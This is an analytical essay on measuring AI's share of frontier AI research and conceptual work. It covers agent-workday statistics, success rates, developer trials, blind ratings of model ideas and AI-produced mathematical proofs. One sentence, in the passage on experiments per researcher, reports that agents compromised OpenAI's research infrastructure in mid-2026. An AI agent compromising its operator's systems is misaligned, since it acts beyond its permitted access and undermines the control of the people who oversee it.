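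A list like this still needs a way to add up the tasks, and how they are weighted matters a great deal for conceptual work. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research AI itself performs. By the company's index, its model Claude led 26% of the work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February, where leading means roughly what it does at Epoch AI's level 4. The index weights each task by the human working time it takes, so if a researcher chooses a project in an afternoon and then spends three months carrying it out, AI could lead 99% of that work without taking any part in choosing the project.

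### What OpenAI's agents spend their time on

The most detailed figures come from two reports that OpenAI published about its own research staff. *Research acceleration* (September 2026) announced that the company had an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, up from less than one before June. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) put the October average at 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher.

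An agent-workday is eight hours of running time. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that 3.1 agent-workdays means agents ran for a combined 24.8 hours per eight-hour human day, often several at once. It doesn't mean that each researcher gained the output of three colleagues, because an agent that tries the same failed repair ten times adds to the total, and a new model that did the same work in half the time would halve it. Spending is also a poor measure of output. At list prices, the median researcher used a little over $600 of AI a day in mid-August and $2,400 in October, and *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the heaviest users reached $23,000. Research results did not quadruple along with median spending between August and October.

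OpenAI also sorted the text its coding agents produced into Epoch AI's phases. In January most of it was code for research and infrastructure. By August every category had grown, with notable increases in technical help and in monitoring runs. High-level planning was still a very small fraction of the text.

That last finding is weaker evidence than it seems that people do the conceptual work themselves. Plans are shorter than code, so planning would probably be a small share of the text even if agents did all the planning and coding. The count also covers only coding agents, so it may leave out conversations in which a researcher discusses next month's direction with an ordinary chatbot.

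The evidence on troubleshooting is better because it comes from researchers' behaviour rather than their opinions. Several OpenAI teams held office hours for colleagues whose experiments had broken. Attendance fell in 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Fewer people now post in one of the main internal channels for technical help, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel to which those requests have moved.

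OpenAI's researchers also contribute code faster, and in August the number of experiments per active experimenter was the highest since tracking began in January 2025. But the company's computing power grew a lot over the same period, which would have raised the number of experiments anyway. The count also doesn't distinguish tests of new ideas from tests of equipment. Between July 20 and August 6, after agents compromised OpenAI's research infrastructure, most of the computing power for reinforcement learning experiments on its Astra models went to runs that tested safety and security changes.

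Experiments per researcher are still a better measure than lines of code, because they are one step closer to a result. *Where is the acceleration of science?* (2026) cites estimates by the economists Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang that AI use increases lines of code more than tenfold but software releases far less. Chen and Stratton (2026) found in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* that code review is one reason. Using records of 300 million work events at 718 firms, they compared firms that had adopted AI coding tools with firms that had not yet done so. The tools made coding more productive, but only part of the gain reached the firms' output. Where firms used agents, code reviews took longer, reviewers wrote more comments, and a larger share of the code needed revision.

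### Success rates, and what they leave out

The November report's main result is about how often agents finish what researchers give them. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives the figures:

| Time the task would take a person | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

These are tasks that agents completed without human help. The September report also counted successes with human help, and over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the preceding six months had needed at least one intervention. Someone who quotes a success rate without saying whether it includes those successes could easily be off by a factor of two.

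Success also varied by type of task. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users. Both are routine work in the build and run phases. So a low success rate doesn't show that a task is conceptual, and a lack of ideas can't fully explain why current agents do better at some tasks than others.

The doubling since March has a complication that The Rundown AI notes, which is that researchers changed what they delegated. Let $w_k$ be the share of delegated tasks that are of type $k$ and $s_k$ the success rate on that type. The overall success rate is $S = \sum_k w_k s_k$, and its change between March and October splits into two parts:

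$$\Delta S = \sum_k w_k^{\text{Mar}}\,\Delta s_k + \sum_k s_k^{\text{Oct}}\,\Delta w_k.$$

The first sum measures improvement at a fixed mix of tasks, and the second measures the effect of the change in mix. The second can be large. Suppose there were only two types of task, with constant success rates of 70% and 10%. If the easy type grew from 22% to 60% of delegated tasks, overall success would rise from 23% to 46%, although the agents had not improved.

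The evidence doesn't establish that this happened. As researchers learn which tasks agents do well, they will delegate more of them, which raises the success rate. But OpenAI also found that researchers were delegating longer and higher-level tasks than before, which would lower it. Holding the task mix fixed at March's would show how much of the improvement is real. Even then, the figures would cover only the tasks that researchers thought worth delegating. A researcher who expects an agent to be useless at choosing a research direction won't ask it to, so the data won't include its failures at that task.

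The September report also leaves out some of the work that researchers do delegate. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether each task had succeeded, and excluded tasks whose outcome was uncertain. If 40 tasks out of 100 succeed, 40 fail and 20 are unclear, this method gives a success rate of 50%, while the true rate could be anything from 40% to 60%. The error matters because unclear outcomes are almost certainly not spread evenly across kinds of work. Anyone can see whether a broken training run has started again, but whether a proposed research idea was any good may stay unclear for months. Excluding uncertain outcomes therefore probably removes more conceptual work than routine work, so the published rate applies less well to more conceptual tasks.

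A success rate is also not yet a speed-up. Suppose a task would take a researcher $h$ hours by hand, and that instructing the agent and checking its work takes $d$ hours. The agent succeeds with probability $q$, and when it fails the researcher does the whole task by hand. The expected time is $d + (1-q)h$, so the task speed-up is

$$\frac{h}{d + (1-q)h}.$$

For a three-hour task that needs half an hour of instructing and checking, a success rate of 23% gives a speed-up of 1.07, 46% gives 1.4, and 79% gives about 2.7. Delegation saves time only when the success rate $q$ is greater than $d/h$, the instructing and checking time divided by the task's length, which here is one in six. This model is crude because it leaves out useful material in failed attempts and assumes, optimistically, that the researcher notices every failure.

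The model shows why conceptual work is harder to speed up, even with a very good agent. If the agent never fails, the speed-up is $h/d$. Fixing a broken training run might take a researcher a day, but confirming the agent's repair takes only minutes. If an idea would take a researcher three hours to come up with, and the agent's version takes two hours to explain and judge, even a perfect agent speeds up the work only 1.5 times.

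Agents also succeed at real tasks much less often than benchmarks suggest. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) reports that benchmark-based estimates of the length of task agents complete 80% of the time are 33 times the length in OpenAI's internal data and 41 times the length in Google's. Benchmark tasks usually come with complete instructions and a clear way to score the answer, and Naam thinks real work is far messier. Poor instructions from researchers may explain some of the gap. Benchmarks have also become less informative. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

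### Trials, logs and self-reports

The cleanest way to measure a task speed-up is a randomised trial. METR ran the best-known one from February to June 2025, with 16 experienced programmers working on established open-source projects they knew well. The researchers randomly assigned each of 246 tasks to allow or forbid AI tools (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), but the programmers believed afterwards that AI had made them about 20% faster.

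This result came from tools that are now out of date. METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, 10 of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. AI cut the time per task by 18% for the returning developers, a speed-up of about 1.2x, with an interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase. For the new recruits, it cut the time by only 4%, with an interval from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase.

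METR doesn't trust these numbers, and we can learn more about current AI from its reasons than from the numbers. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that more and more developers refused to do half their work without AI, even for $50 an hour. METR had paid $150 an hour in the first trial, so the lower rate probably played a part. Of the developers who joined, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One avoided any task that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take twenty.

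A trial can understate how much time AI saves if developers withhold the tasks it helps with most. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours by hand. AI cuts two of them to one hour each and the other eight to nine hours each, reducing the total from 100 hours to 74, a saving of 26%. If the developer withholds the two tasks that AI speeds up most, the trial finds a saving of only 10%. For this reason, METR thinks its estimates are probably too low and that developers were faster with AI in early 2026 than a year before. But it calls the data very weak evidence for how much faster.

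Agents also make it hard to measure how long a task took. Developers often started an unrelated task while an agent worked, and then could not tell how much time they had spent on each. METR is considering several new study designs. Randomising by developer instead of by task would stop developers from withholding individual tasks, but the most enthusiastic users would be even less willing to take part. Giving everyone the same fixed tasks would also prevent withholding, but the study would then measure work that developers had not chosen to do.

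This kind of trial is particularly hard to run on conceptual research. Developers had to write down each task before METR assigned it, but in conceptual research, finding the task is often most of the work. Tasks also have to end within the trial, and a new idea may take years or never come.

Usage logs avoid the recruitment problem because people go on working as usual. They cover far more tasks than any trial and include the heaviest users, whom METR was losing. But they don't include the same tasks done without AI. OpenAI sorts its tasks by an estimate of how long each would take a person, so any speed-up calculated from its logs depends on that estimate. Chen and Stratton's design partly fixes this by using firms that had not yet adopted the tools as a comparison, but there is no such comparison within a single laboratory where everyone uses agents.

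Self-reports are the easiest method to use and the only one that can easily cover every phase, including deciding and designing, but they have a poor record. In the 2025 trial, programmers' estimates of how AI had affected their speed were off by almost 40 percentage points. More recent surveys are hard to interpret for other reasons. According to InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI* (2026), the share of developers who said AI saved them at least ten hours a week fell from 68% to 26% in a year in surveys by the software company Atlassian, even though AI tools got much better over that year. Developers may have begun comparing their weeks with the previous year's AI-assisted weeks, or counting the time they spend correcting AI.

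AI can also speed up a task by much more than it increases the value of the work. In a May 2026 survey, METR (2026) asked technical workers how much more value they created with AI, and gave the example of a researcher who uses AI to build an interactive dashboard. The dashboard would have taken far longer without AI, so the speed-up is huge, but the dashboard adds little value because the project hardly needed it.

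OpenAI's November survey of 101 people asked how much of their team they would give up for three months of access to the best agents. The median answer was 40%. If the remaining 60% with agents would get as much done as the whole team without them, each person becomes about 1.7 times as productive. That figure is plausible, but it comes from a hypothetical trade, and people would presumably give up their least productive colleagues first. It also combines all six phases, so it cannot separate faster ideas from faster engineering. Measurements of a whole laboratory, such as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), cannot do so by themselves either.

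### Deciding and designing

In the decide phase, according to the September report, people at OpenAI still set the priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale a system up. This describes who has the authority, which a company might keep with people even if agents would choose better. Agents can also influence decisions without making them. An agent that summarises forty experiments and puts one at the top has probably affected what happens next, but that work would count as analysis rather than deciding.

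The people OpenAI interviewed for the November report criticized agents' research judgement and complained about "AI slop". These complaints are about quality, so they are more direct evidence about research taste than token counts are. But they are opinions, and interviews can't show how often the agents' judgement was worse than a colleague's would have been.

The interviews contain the most interesting evidence on design in either report. OpenAI sampled the ideas behind its model GPT-6 Astra, and the interviewees credited them to people. For the later GPT-6.2 Astra, they said Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped generate key insights about pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. If they are right, a language model has already contributed to the ideas behind its successor, and the change came within one generation of models.

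The strength of this evidence depends on what "helped" means. Codex might have done conceptual work by proposing the insight, or fast routine work by running the experiment in which a researcher noticed something. People are also bad at remembering where an idea came from, and OpenAI has an interest in crediting Codex. Still, the report is some evidence against the view that current models contribute nothing to design, and one of the researchers had "no confidence" of keeping an edge in ideas.

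Data from other sciences suggest that agents' coding logs miss much of this kind of use. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) analysed over half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists who use ChatGPT. Reading and writing made up more than half of the average scientist's use, but OpenAI's summary of the study, which has the same title, adds that 68% of the scientists had used ChatGPT to develop research ideas. When they were exploring possible directions, they often asked it to propose what to investigate. Once they were working on a specific question, they typically supplied the idea themselves and asked ChatGPT to refine or evaluate it.

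So scientists do use models in the early stages of research, at least those who signed up for a ChatGPT plan. We can't tell from the logs whether they ended up with better questions or reached them sooner. Of the scientists surveyed, 98% expect AI to speed up discovery in their field, but their most common reason was that research tasks get done faster.

A laboratory could find out more by recording every research proposal on the day it is made, noting whether a person or an agent made it, and tracking it until researchers drop it or build it into a finished model. The record would have to include the agents' bad proposals and the hours people spent reading them.

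## Testing the research ideas that language models propose

Even with such a record, someone would have to decide which proposals were good. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out that conceptual work is harder to evaluate than empirical work. Other people can repeat an experiment, but specialists rely mostly on their own judgement to assess a new framing, and they often disagree.

Researchers have found two ways to test the ideas that models propose. They can ask experts to rate ideas without knowing who proposed them, and perhaps then carry the ideas out. Or they can check whether a model arrives at an idea that people have already had but the model has never seen. Many of these experiments test the easier kind of conceptual work, because they are about machine learning, where researchers can try an idea out.

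### Blind ratings

The first large study used a model from June 2024, so its scores are out of date, but its design is still useful. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) paid 49 researchers in natural language processing to write one idea each and had a language-model agent write ideas on the same topics. They limited the ideas to prompting, which means changing a model's instructions to get better answers, so that the ideas would be cheap to carry out later. Then 79 researchers wrote 298 reviews, with scores from 1 to 10.

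People and the agent filled in the same template, and a language model rewrote every proposal in one style. In a small check, experts who tried to tell the agent's rewritten proposals from the human ones were right half the time, no better than guessing.

The agent retrieved papers on each topic, wrote 4,000 short ideas, discarded near-duplicates and ranked the rest in a tournament where the model chose the better of two proposals. One of the study's researchers picked a third set of ideas from the same pool by hand.

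| Average score | Human ideas | Agent's picks | Researcher's picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.84 | 5.64 | 5.81 |
| Excitement | 4.55 | 5.19 | 5.46 |
| Feasibility | 6.61 | 6.34 | 6.44 |
| Overall | 4.68 | 4.85 | 5.34 |

The lead in novelty was statistically significant however Si and colleagues analysed the data, and the difference in feasibility was not.

The human ideas that the agent beat were fairly typical for their writers, and probably not their best. Of the 49 writers, 37 came up with their idea specifically for the study, within a ten-day limit, and on average the writers placed their idea in the top 43% of their past ideas.

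The reviewers also often disagreed with each other. Si and colleagues used half of the reviewers to pick out the best and worst quarters of the ideas, and the other half agreed with the sorting 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. On the same measure, reviewers of finished papers at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, agreed 72% of the time.

### Carrying the ideas out

In the follow-up, *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) randomly assigned one idea to each of 43 researchers. Of these ideas, 19 came from people and 24 from the model. Each researcher spent an average of 103 hours implementing the idea and writing a short paper, and could change details of the experiments but not the method. Another 58 researchers then reviewed the papers and code without knowing where the ideas came from.

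| Average score | Human ideas, before and after | Model ideas, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 → 4.90 | 5.78 → 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 → 4.48 | 5.65 → 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 → 4.78 | 6.00 → 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 → 3.97 | 5.38 → 3.41 |

The scores of the model's ideas fell significantly more than those of the human ideas on all four measures. But if each idea counts once, none of the differences between the final scores is significant. The experiment therefore shows that the model's lead disappeared, but not that the human ideas were better.

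Si and colleagues think the scores dropped mainly because reviewers of a proposal tend to assume that the method will work. Once reviewers had results, they noticed missing comparisons, high computing costs and methods that barely improved on simpler ones. Careless implementation doesn't seem to explain the drop, since reviewers gave both groups almost the same scores for faithfulness to the original idea and for code quality. To save money, the researchers used automatic scoring in six of the model's proposals that had called for human raters, but leaving those six out did not change the result.

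That explains the effectiveness scores, but the novelty scores are harder to explain. They fell by a full point after execution, even though the method was the same. I suspect novelty scores partly reflect how much a reviewer likes a proposal, since they had a correlation of 0.73 with overall scores in the 2024 study. If so, some of the model's original lead came from proposals that sounded promising. Scores before and after execution were only weakly correlated in most cases, and for excitement about model ideas the correlation was moderately negative. Funding the model ideas that experts found most exciting might therefore have worked no better than choosing at random.

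Both studies also treated an idea as finished once someone had written it down, whereas researchers normally revise an idea when the first experiment fails. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) represents research as a graph of questions, results and insights. It traces the two studies in this way and ends with the step they left out, feeding experimental results back into the ideas.

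Another successor, *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026), compares the distribution of model ideas with the distribution of ideas in papers by people. This can reveal repetition that scoring ideas one at a time would miss, since a hundred proposals might each impress a reviewer even if they were all versions of the same idea.

### Rediscovering published ideas

A tester can give a language model a problem that researchers have already solved and hide the solution, instead of asking whether the model's idea looks good. *AInstein* (Mishra, Sahu and colleagues, 2025) did this with 1,214 papers from ICLR 2025. A language model turned each abstract into a problem statement that left out the solution. A second model, without internet access, proposed a method and revised it using its own criticism and another model's. A judge model then decided whether the proposed method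 would solve the problem and whether it matched the published method.

The best solver, the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B, succeeded on 74% of the problems and matched the published approach on 19%. Mishra and colleagues conclude that the models were solving problems, not recalling answers. The low match rate suggests that the solver was not reciting the papers, but it could still have recalled a standard method from elsewhere. For one problem, about making a network's confidence more accurate, the published solution borrowed from spiking neural networks, which imitate the pulses of real neurons. Two models instead proposed well-known probabilistic methods, which can count as successes without being new.

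In another case the same two models both proposed the published idea, which was to extend a Hopfield network, a kind of associative memory, to hyperbolic space, whose curved geometry suits hierarchies. This is more impressive, provided that neither model's training data included an early version of the paper. Mishra and colleagues acknowledge that some of the papers may have been public before the models' training data ended.

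The models did worst when the solution came from a distant field. In one paper, AI agents were sped up by borrowing speculative execution from processor design, where a processor starts instructions before it knows whether it will need them. The models suggested practical optimisations, such as storing earlier results for reuse, which would help but missed the main idea. Mishra and colleagues think this failure is general, although the models they tested are far behind the strongest ones of late 2026.

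They also ran a blind comparison with 20 researchers on problems from ICLR 2026, which the models could not have seen. Excluding ties, the researchers judged the model's solution better than the published one at solving the problem 73.5% of the time, and more original 65% of the time. But nobody had carried out the models' solutions, and the results of Si and colleagues show that ratings can change a lot once ideas are carried out.

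Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *ResearchBench*, split discovery into three steps that a tester can score separately. A model first finds an inspiration, meaning a piece of knowledge not yet linked to the problem. It then combines the inspiration with the background to form a hypothesis, and finally it ranks the hypotheses. In their example, the background is a network made of several layers of logistic regression, the inspiration is the chain rule from calculus, and the hypothesis is backpropagation, the method that trains neural networks. For a background $b$, inspirations $i_1, \ldots, i_k$ and a body of literature $I$, the probability of reaching hypothesis $h$ is roughly

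$$P(h \mid b) \approx \prod_{j=1}^{k} P(i_j \mid b, h_{j-1}, I)\; P(h_j \mid b, i_j, h_{j-1}),$$

where $h_j$ is the hypothesis after $j$ inspirations. Because the probabilities multiply, ideas that need several inspirations are much harder to reach. A model that finds each inspiration 46% of the time would find two in a row only about 21% of the time, even before it tried to combine them.

The benchmark covers 1,386 papers from 2024 in 12 disciplines. For each paper, models received the titles and abstracts of 75 other papers, two or three of which had inspired the work. GPT-4o, the best model, found 83% of the true inspirations when it selected 15 of the 75 papers, and 46% when it selected only three. Random selection would find 20% and 4%. Liu and colleagues also report good performance on combining and ranking.

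Picking an inspiration from a short list is easier than thinking of it, because someone has already put the right paper on the list. When GPT-4o could keep only three papers, it kept about 10% of the wrong papers that were close to the topic but only 0.09% of the wrong papers from other disciplines. This preference helps when the inspiration is close to the topic, but it could make a model pass over a useful paper from another discipline, which would fit the failures in *AInstein*.

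The benchmark's design also assumes that a hypothesis is a combination of things already in the literature, so a model could score perfectly and show only what Benson-Tilsen calls algebraic skill.

### Models that know only old text

It is hard to be sure that an idea is absent from a modern model's training data, so some researchers train models only on text from before a known discovery. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. They propose testing whether such models can arrive at later inventions, such as Turing's 1936 account of computing machines or the 1942 patent for xerography. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has suggested a harder test, in which a model with a 1911 training cutoff has to discover general relativity.

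Keeping modern information out of the training data is difficult. Modern editions add introductions and footnotes to old books, and some files carry the wrong date. Despite a filter for anachronisms, talkie learned about the United Nations and the postwar division of Germany. Conventional scanning software makes so many mistakes that a model trained on its output learns only 30% as efficiently as one trained on human transcriptions, while newer AI-based scanners sometimes insert modern facts. Levine and colleagues also used Claude to judge talkie's answers during later training, which they say inevitably gives the model some modern habits.

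One way to check for leaks is to measure how much worse a model predicts text from after its cutoff. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) reports that TypewriterLM, which has a 1913 cutoff, needs about 30% more bits per byte to encode later text than earlier text. For talkie the figure is 41%. The increase should be smaller for a model that had read a lot of later text, but this check would miss a single sentence that revealed a discovery.

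The early results are mostly failures. *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026), a Chinese newspaper's account of reporting by Nature, reports that the independent researcher Michael Hla trained a model called Machina Mirabilis on text from before 1900. Hla described physical puzzles to it, including the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. The model once answered that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to the idea of the photon, but it usually produced plausible period physics without understanding. Even when Hla supplied the thought experiment about the lift that had helped Einstein, the model did not arrive at general relativity.

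I would not read much into these failures yet, because the models are so weak. Levine and colleagues were still working toward a model at the level of GPT-3, which dates from 2020. When they gave models trained on old text some example Python programs and asked for new ones, every correct answer was a single simple line or a small change to an example. I would not expect a modern model with those abilities to discover relativity either. A fairer test would first remove some less remarkable results of the period from the training data and check that the model could derive them. If it could, but consistently missed the conceptual leaps, the failures would mean much more.

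张 also describes a July 2026 experiment that avoided the leaks by using simulated data. The computer scientist Sendhil Mullainathan and colleagues gave an orbital-mechanics model data from invented planetary systems that obeyed Newton's laws, and the model produced a different wrong law of gravity for each system. This suggests that a model can learn useful patterns in data without finding the law behind them. The result may not apply to language models, which have broader knowledge than a model fitted to orbits.

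In *The Einstein Test*, Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues (2026) propose that a committee of experts choose the breakthrough and assemble everything known before it. The system could train on that material and consult it during the test. Leaving the choice to a committee is sensible because developers who knew the target could easily, perhaps unintentionally, choose training data or prompts that point toward it.

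### Systems that write whole papers

In automated research systems for machine learning, a language model proposes an idea, writes the code, runs the experiments and drafts the paper. The best known is the AI Scientist, from 2024. In principle, such systems solve the problem that Si and colleagues found, because they have to carry out what they propose. But Si and colleagues point out that the builders of these systems have relied on automatic judges and occasionally sent hand-picked papers to human reviewers. In Si and colleagues' 2024 study, the AI Scientist's automatic reviewer agreed with the experts' sorting of ideas into best and worst 43% of the time, which is below chance.

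*AI isn’t ready to research itself* (Nature, 2026) describes a more recent test, which had an agentic system develop concepts from two computer-science papers. The system succeeded, but the papers' original authors were not impressed. They were well placed to judge whether the additions mattered, though they may also have been harder to impress because the work extended their own. Two papers are too few to settle much, and people supplied the starting concepts, so the test is better evidence of whether the system can develop ideas than of whether it can come up with them.

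### How a tester's choices change the result

A tester has to decide whether an idea must be new to the reviewers, to the whole literature, or only to the model. If it only has to be new to the reviewers, an old idea they don't know will count as novel. In the 2024 study, 80 of the 298 reviews linked to earlier papers to explain why an idea was not new, and other reviewers may have missed such papers. Requiring that an idea be new to the whole literature fixes this, but then a model gets no credit for working out a known idea independently. Rediscovery tests give credit for this, but they count an equally good alternative as a miss.

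A test can overstate a model's originality if the training cutoff is late enough to let in early drafts and conference talks, or if the problem statement hints at the solution. But excluding memorised ideas very strictly leaves so little training text that the model may fail because it lacks ordinary knowledge.

The number of attempts matters too. If good ideas are rare, a single attempt will usually miss them, while a thousand attempts can make a lucky guess look like skill. For talkie's programming test, Levine and colleagues counted a problem as solved if any of 100 attempts worked, which is reasonable because a computer can find the one that works. But a person has to pick out a good research idea, and a tester who already knows about photons will recognise a promising remark about pulses of light that a physicist in 1900 might have ignored.

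The choice of judge model can change the scores a lot. Mishra and colleagues repeated their evaluation with a judge from the Qwen family instead of GPT-OSS-120B. The Qwen solver's success rate rose from 44% to 67%, and GPT-OSS-120B's rose from 74% to 84%. The ranking of the solvers stayed the same, so it is more trustworthy than the percentages.

### One pool of ideas, two pickers

Suppose a model writes 1,000 ideas whose true quality follows a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the average. Someone then picks the idea that looks best. If the picker's judgement has a correlation of $\rho$ with true quality, the expected quality of the chosen idea is

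$$E[q] = \rho\, m_n,$$

where $m_n$ is the expected value of the largest of $n$ random draws from a standard bell curve. For 1,000 ideas, $m_n$ is about 3.24.

Suppose the expert's judgement has a correlation of 0.5 with true quality and the model's has a correlation of 0.1. The expert's choice then has an expected quality of 1.62, about as good as an idea at the 95th percentile of the pool, while the model's choice has an expected quality of 0.32, around the 63rd percentile. Reporting only the expert's choice attributes the expert's taste to the model, but reporting only the model's choice hides good ideas that a person could have used.

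Because ideas repeat, the pool contains fewer distinct ideas than the number generated. In the 2024 study, only about 200 of every 4,000 ideas were distinct. If 100 of the 1,000 ideas here are distinct, $m_n$ falls to 2.51, and the two choices are worth 1.25 and 0.25.

Reading the model's ideas takes time that the expert could spend writing their own. Reviewers in that study took about 32 minutes per idea, so reading 100 ideas would take 53 hours. Writers took 5.5 hours per idea, so the expert could write nearly ten ideas in the same time. If the expert judges their own ideas as well as the model's, the best-looking of ten has an expected quality of 0.77 standard deviations above their average. Reading the model's ideas is therefore a better use of time than writing if they are as good on average as the expert's own, but only about equally good if they are half a standard deviation worse.

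A correlation of 0.5 is probably too high, given how poorly ratings of proposals predicted ratings of results. At 0.2, the expert gains 0.50 standard deviations by choosing from the model's pool and 0.31 by choosing from ten ideas of their own, and the advantage disappears once the model's ideas are about a fifth of a standard deviation worse on average. The real data also suggest a smaller gap between the pickers than correlations of 0.5 and 0.1 would give. The researcher's picks scored half a point higher than the agent's overall, on a scale where individual reviews had a standard deviation of about 1.7, and 17 of the 49 picks were the same.

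The same calculation suggests another reason why the model ideas lost so much of their rating in 2025. At a correlation of 0.2, the idea picked as the best of 100 looks 2.51 standard deviations better than average to the person who picked it, but is only 0.50 better. Its rating would fall even if the researcher carried it out perfectly. Each human writer submitted a single idea, so the human ideas went through no comparable selection. The effect in the real study was presumably smaller, because the reviewers had not picked the ideas and would have been misled only where they shared the picker's mistakes. A future study could measure the effect by also carrying out some ideas drawn at random from the model's pool.

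## Deciding whether a mathematical proof by AI contains a new idea

A computer can check every step of a mathematical proof in Lean, so nobody has to rate how promising the proof looks, as they would with a research proposal. Since May 2026, language models have settled several of the most famous conjectures in mathematics. People still disagree about whether any of these proofs contains a new idea and, if so, whether a model or a person had it.

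A computer check can't settle that disagreement because it tests only the logic, as Yates (2026) explains in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*. A valid proof passes whether it applies a standard method at enormous length or builds on a new concept.

### Five questions to ask of a proof

Specialists can answer most of the following questions separately:

- Were the ingredients already known, and to whom?
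- Did experts expect that combination of ingredients to solve the problem?
- Did the solution need a concept that mathematicians did not have?
- Do mathematicians now use the concept, or at least the method, on other problems?
- Who chose the problem, and who steered the work?

Mathematicians normally expect authors to answer some of these questions themselves. Huiberts (2026) writes in *This is normal bad work* that anyone who proves a theorem must at least explain which steps required new ideas and which were well known. She complains that OpenAI did not attribute ideas properly when it released 372 results in 719 files in October 2026. Outside specialists therefore have to trace where the ideas in each argument came from, which takes weeks even for a short one.

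It also matters who already knew the techniques a proof uses. In a problem called quantum parallel repetition, two players who share entangled particles answer a referee's questions without talking to each other. The problem is to determine how quickly their chance of winning $n$ simultaneous rounds falls as $n$ grows, given that they cannot always win one round. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen recalls proving in 2016 that it falls at a polynomial rate and leaving open whether it falls exponentially. An OpenAI model has now proved that it does. The proof starts where Yuen's paper stopped, and then uses techniques "probably known, in some collective fashion, to operator theorists and functional analysts". Each technique may be old, but perhaps no one working on this problem knew all of them.

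The question of steering is narrower than the question of authorship. David Holmes, a co-author of a declaration on AI that thousands of mathematicians have signed, told Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* that an author has traditionally filled several roles, as the person who had the idea, wrote the text, takes responsibility for mistakes and can answer questions about the work. A language model might have the idea without being able to fill the other roles.

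### Searches, old problems and a surprising link

AlphaEvolve, the Google DeepMind system from 2025, is the easiest case to judge. It works in a loop:

1. A person supplies a mediocre program for the problem and a second program that scores its output.
2. A language model reads some of the best programs so far and proposes changes to the code.
3. A computer runs each changed program and scores the result.
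4. The high scorers join the pool that supplies the next prompts.

AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, while applying Volker Strassen's 1969 method twice takes 49. It also found tighter ways to pack hexagons into a larger hexagon. Its most practical result was a rule that made some kernels for Google's Gemini models 23% faster on average. A kernel is a small program that carries out one basic operation on a chip. Gemini's training time fell by only 1%, which would make sense if those kernels had taken up about 5% of it.

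These constructions were new in that no one is known to have proposed them earlier, but they needed no new concept. People had chosen the problems and written the scoring programs, and the language model proposed better changes than random mutation would have.

A tester should first ask whether the ingredients of a proof were already known, as the problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős left open show. In October 2025, OpenAI claimed that its model had solved ten of them. Within days, Thomas Bloom, who maintains an archive of the problems, pointed out that the model had only found solutions already published, as Mentat's *The redemption proof* (2026) recounts. AI systems have since produced real solutions to other Erdős problems. One, from a Gemini-based system, shows that a certain infinite sum of fractions is irrational whenever the whole numbers in it grow fast enough. But many of the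 problems are obscure, and a problem can stay open for fifty years because few people have tried it.

That excuse does not apply to the unit distance problem, which Erdős posed in 1946 and which became a central question in geometry. It asks how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart when someone places $n$ points in the plane. Call the largest possible number $u(n)$. Erdős conjectured that it grows barely faster than $n$ itself, so that for every $\varepsilon > 0$,

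$$u(n) \le n^{1+\varepsilon}$$

once $n$ is large enough. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved this with arrangements that contain roughly $n^{1.014}$ such pairs. The exponent is only slightly above 1, but any fixed excess is enough to refute the conjecture.

Erdős's best arrangement was a square grid. Two grid points are $\sqrt{m}$ apart when the squares of their horizontal and vertical separations add up to $m$. If many pairs of squares add up to $m$, many pairs of points are that far apart, and shrinking the grid turns the distance into 1. The disproof replaces the grid with an arrangement from algebraic number theory, which studies number systems that extend the whole numbers. Live in the Future's *An AI Just Disproved a Conjecture That 80 Years of Mathematicians Couldn't* calls this a cross-domain leap. The two domains were already connected, since counting the grid's unit distances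 depends on number theory, but in eighty years nobody had developed the connection far enough to disprove the conjecture.

Nine mathematicians, including Bloom and the Fields Medalist Tim Gowers, checked the disproof. Gowers later observed that the model "made use of some highly non-trivial mathematics produced by humans", but thought no human should get credit for the solution itself. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* reports that the result came from a straightforward query, and that experts called the method "clever" and "elegant". The model therefore combined human mathematics in an unexpected way, apparently without anyone steering it toward that combination.

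### New objects that fit old definitions

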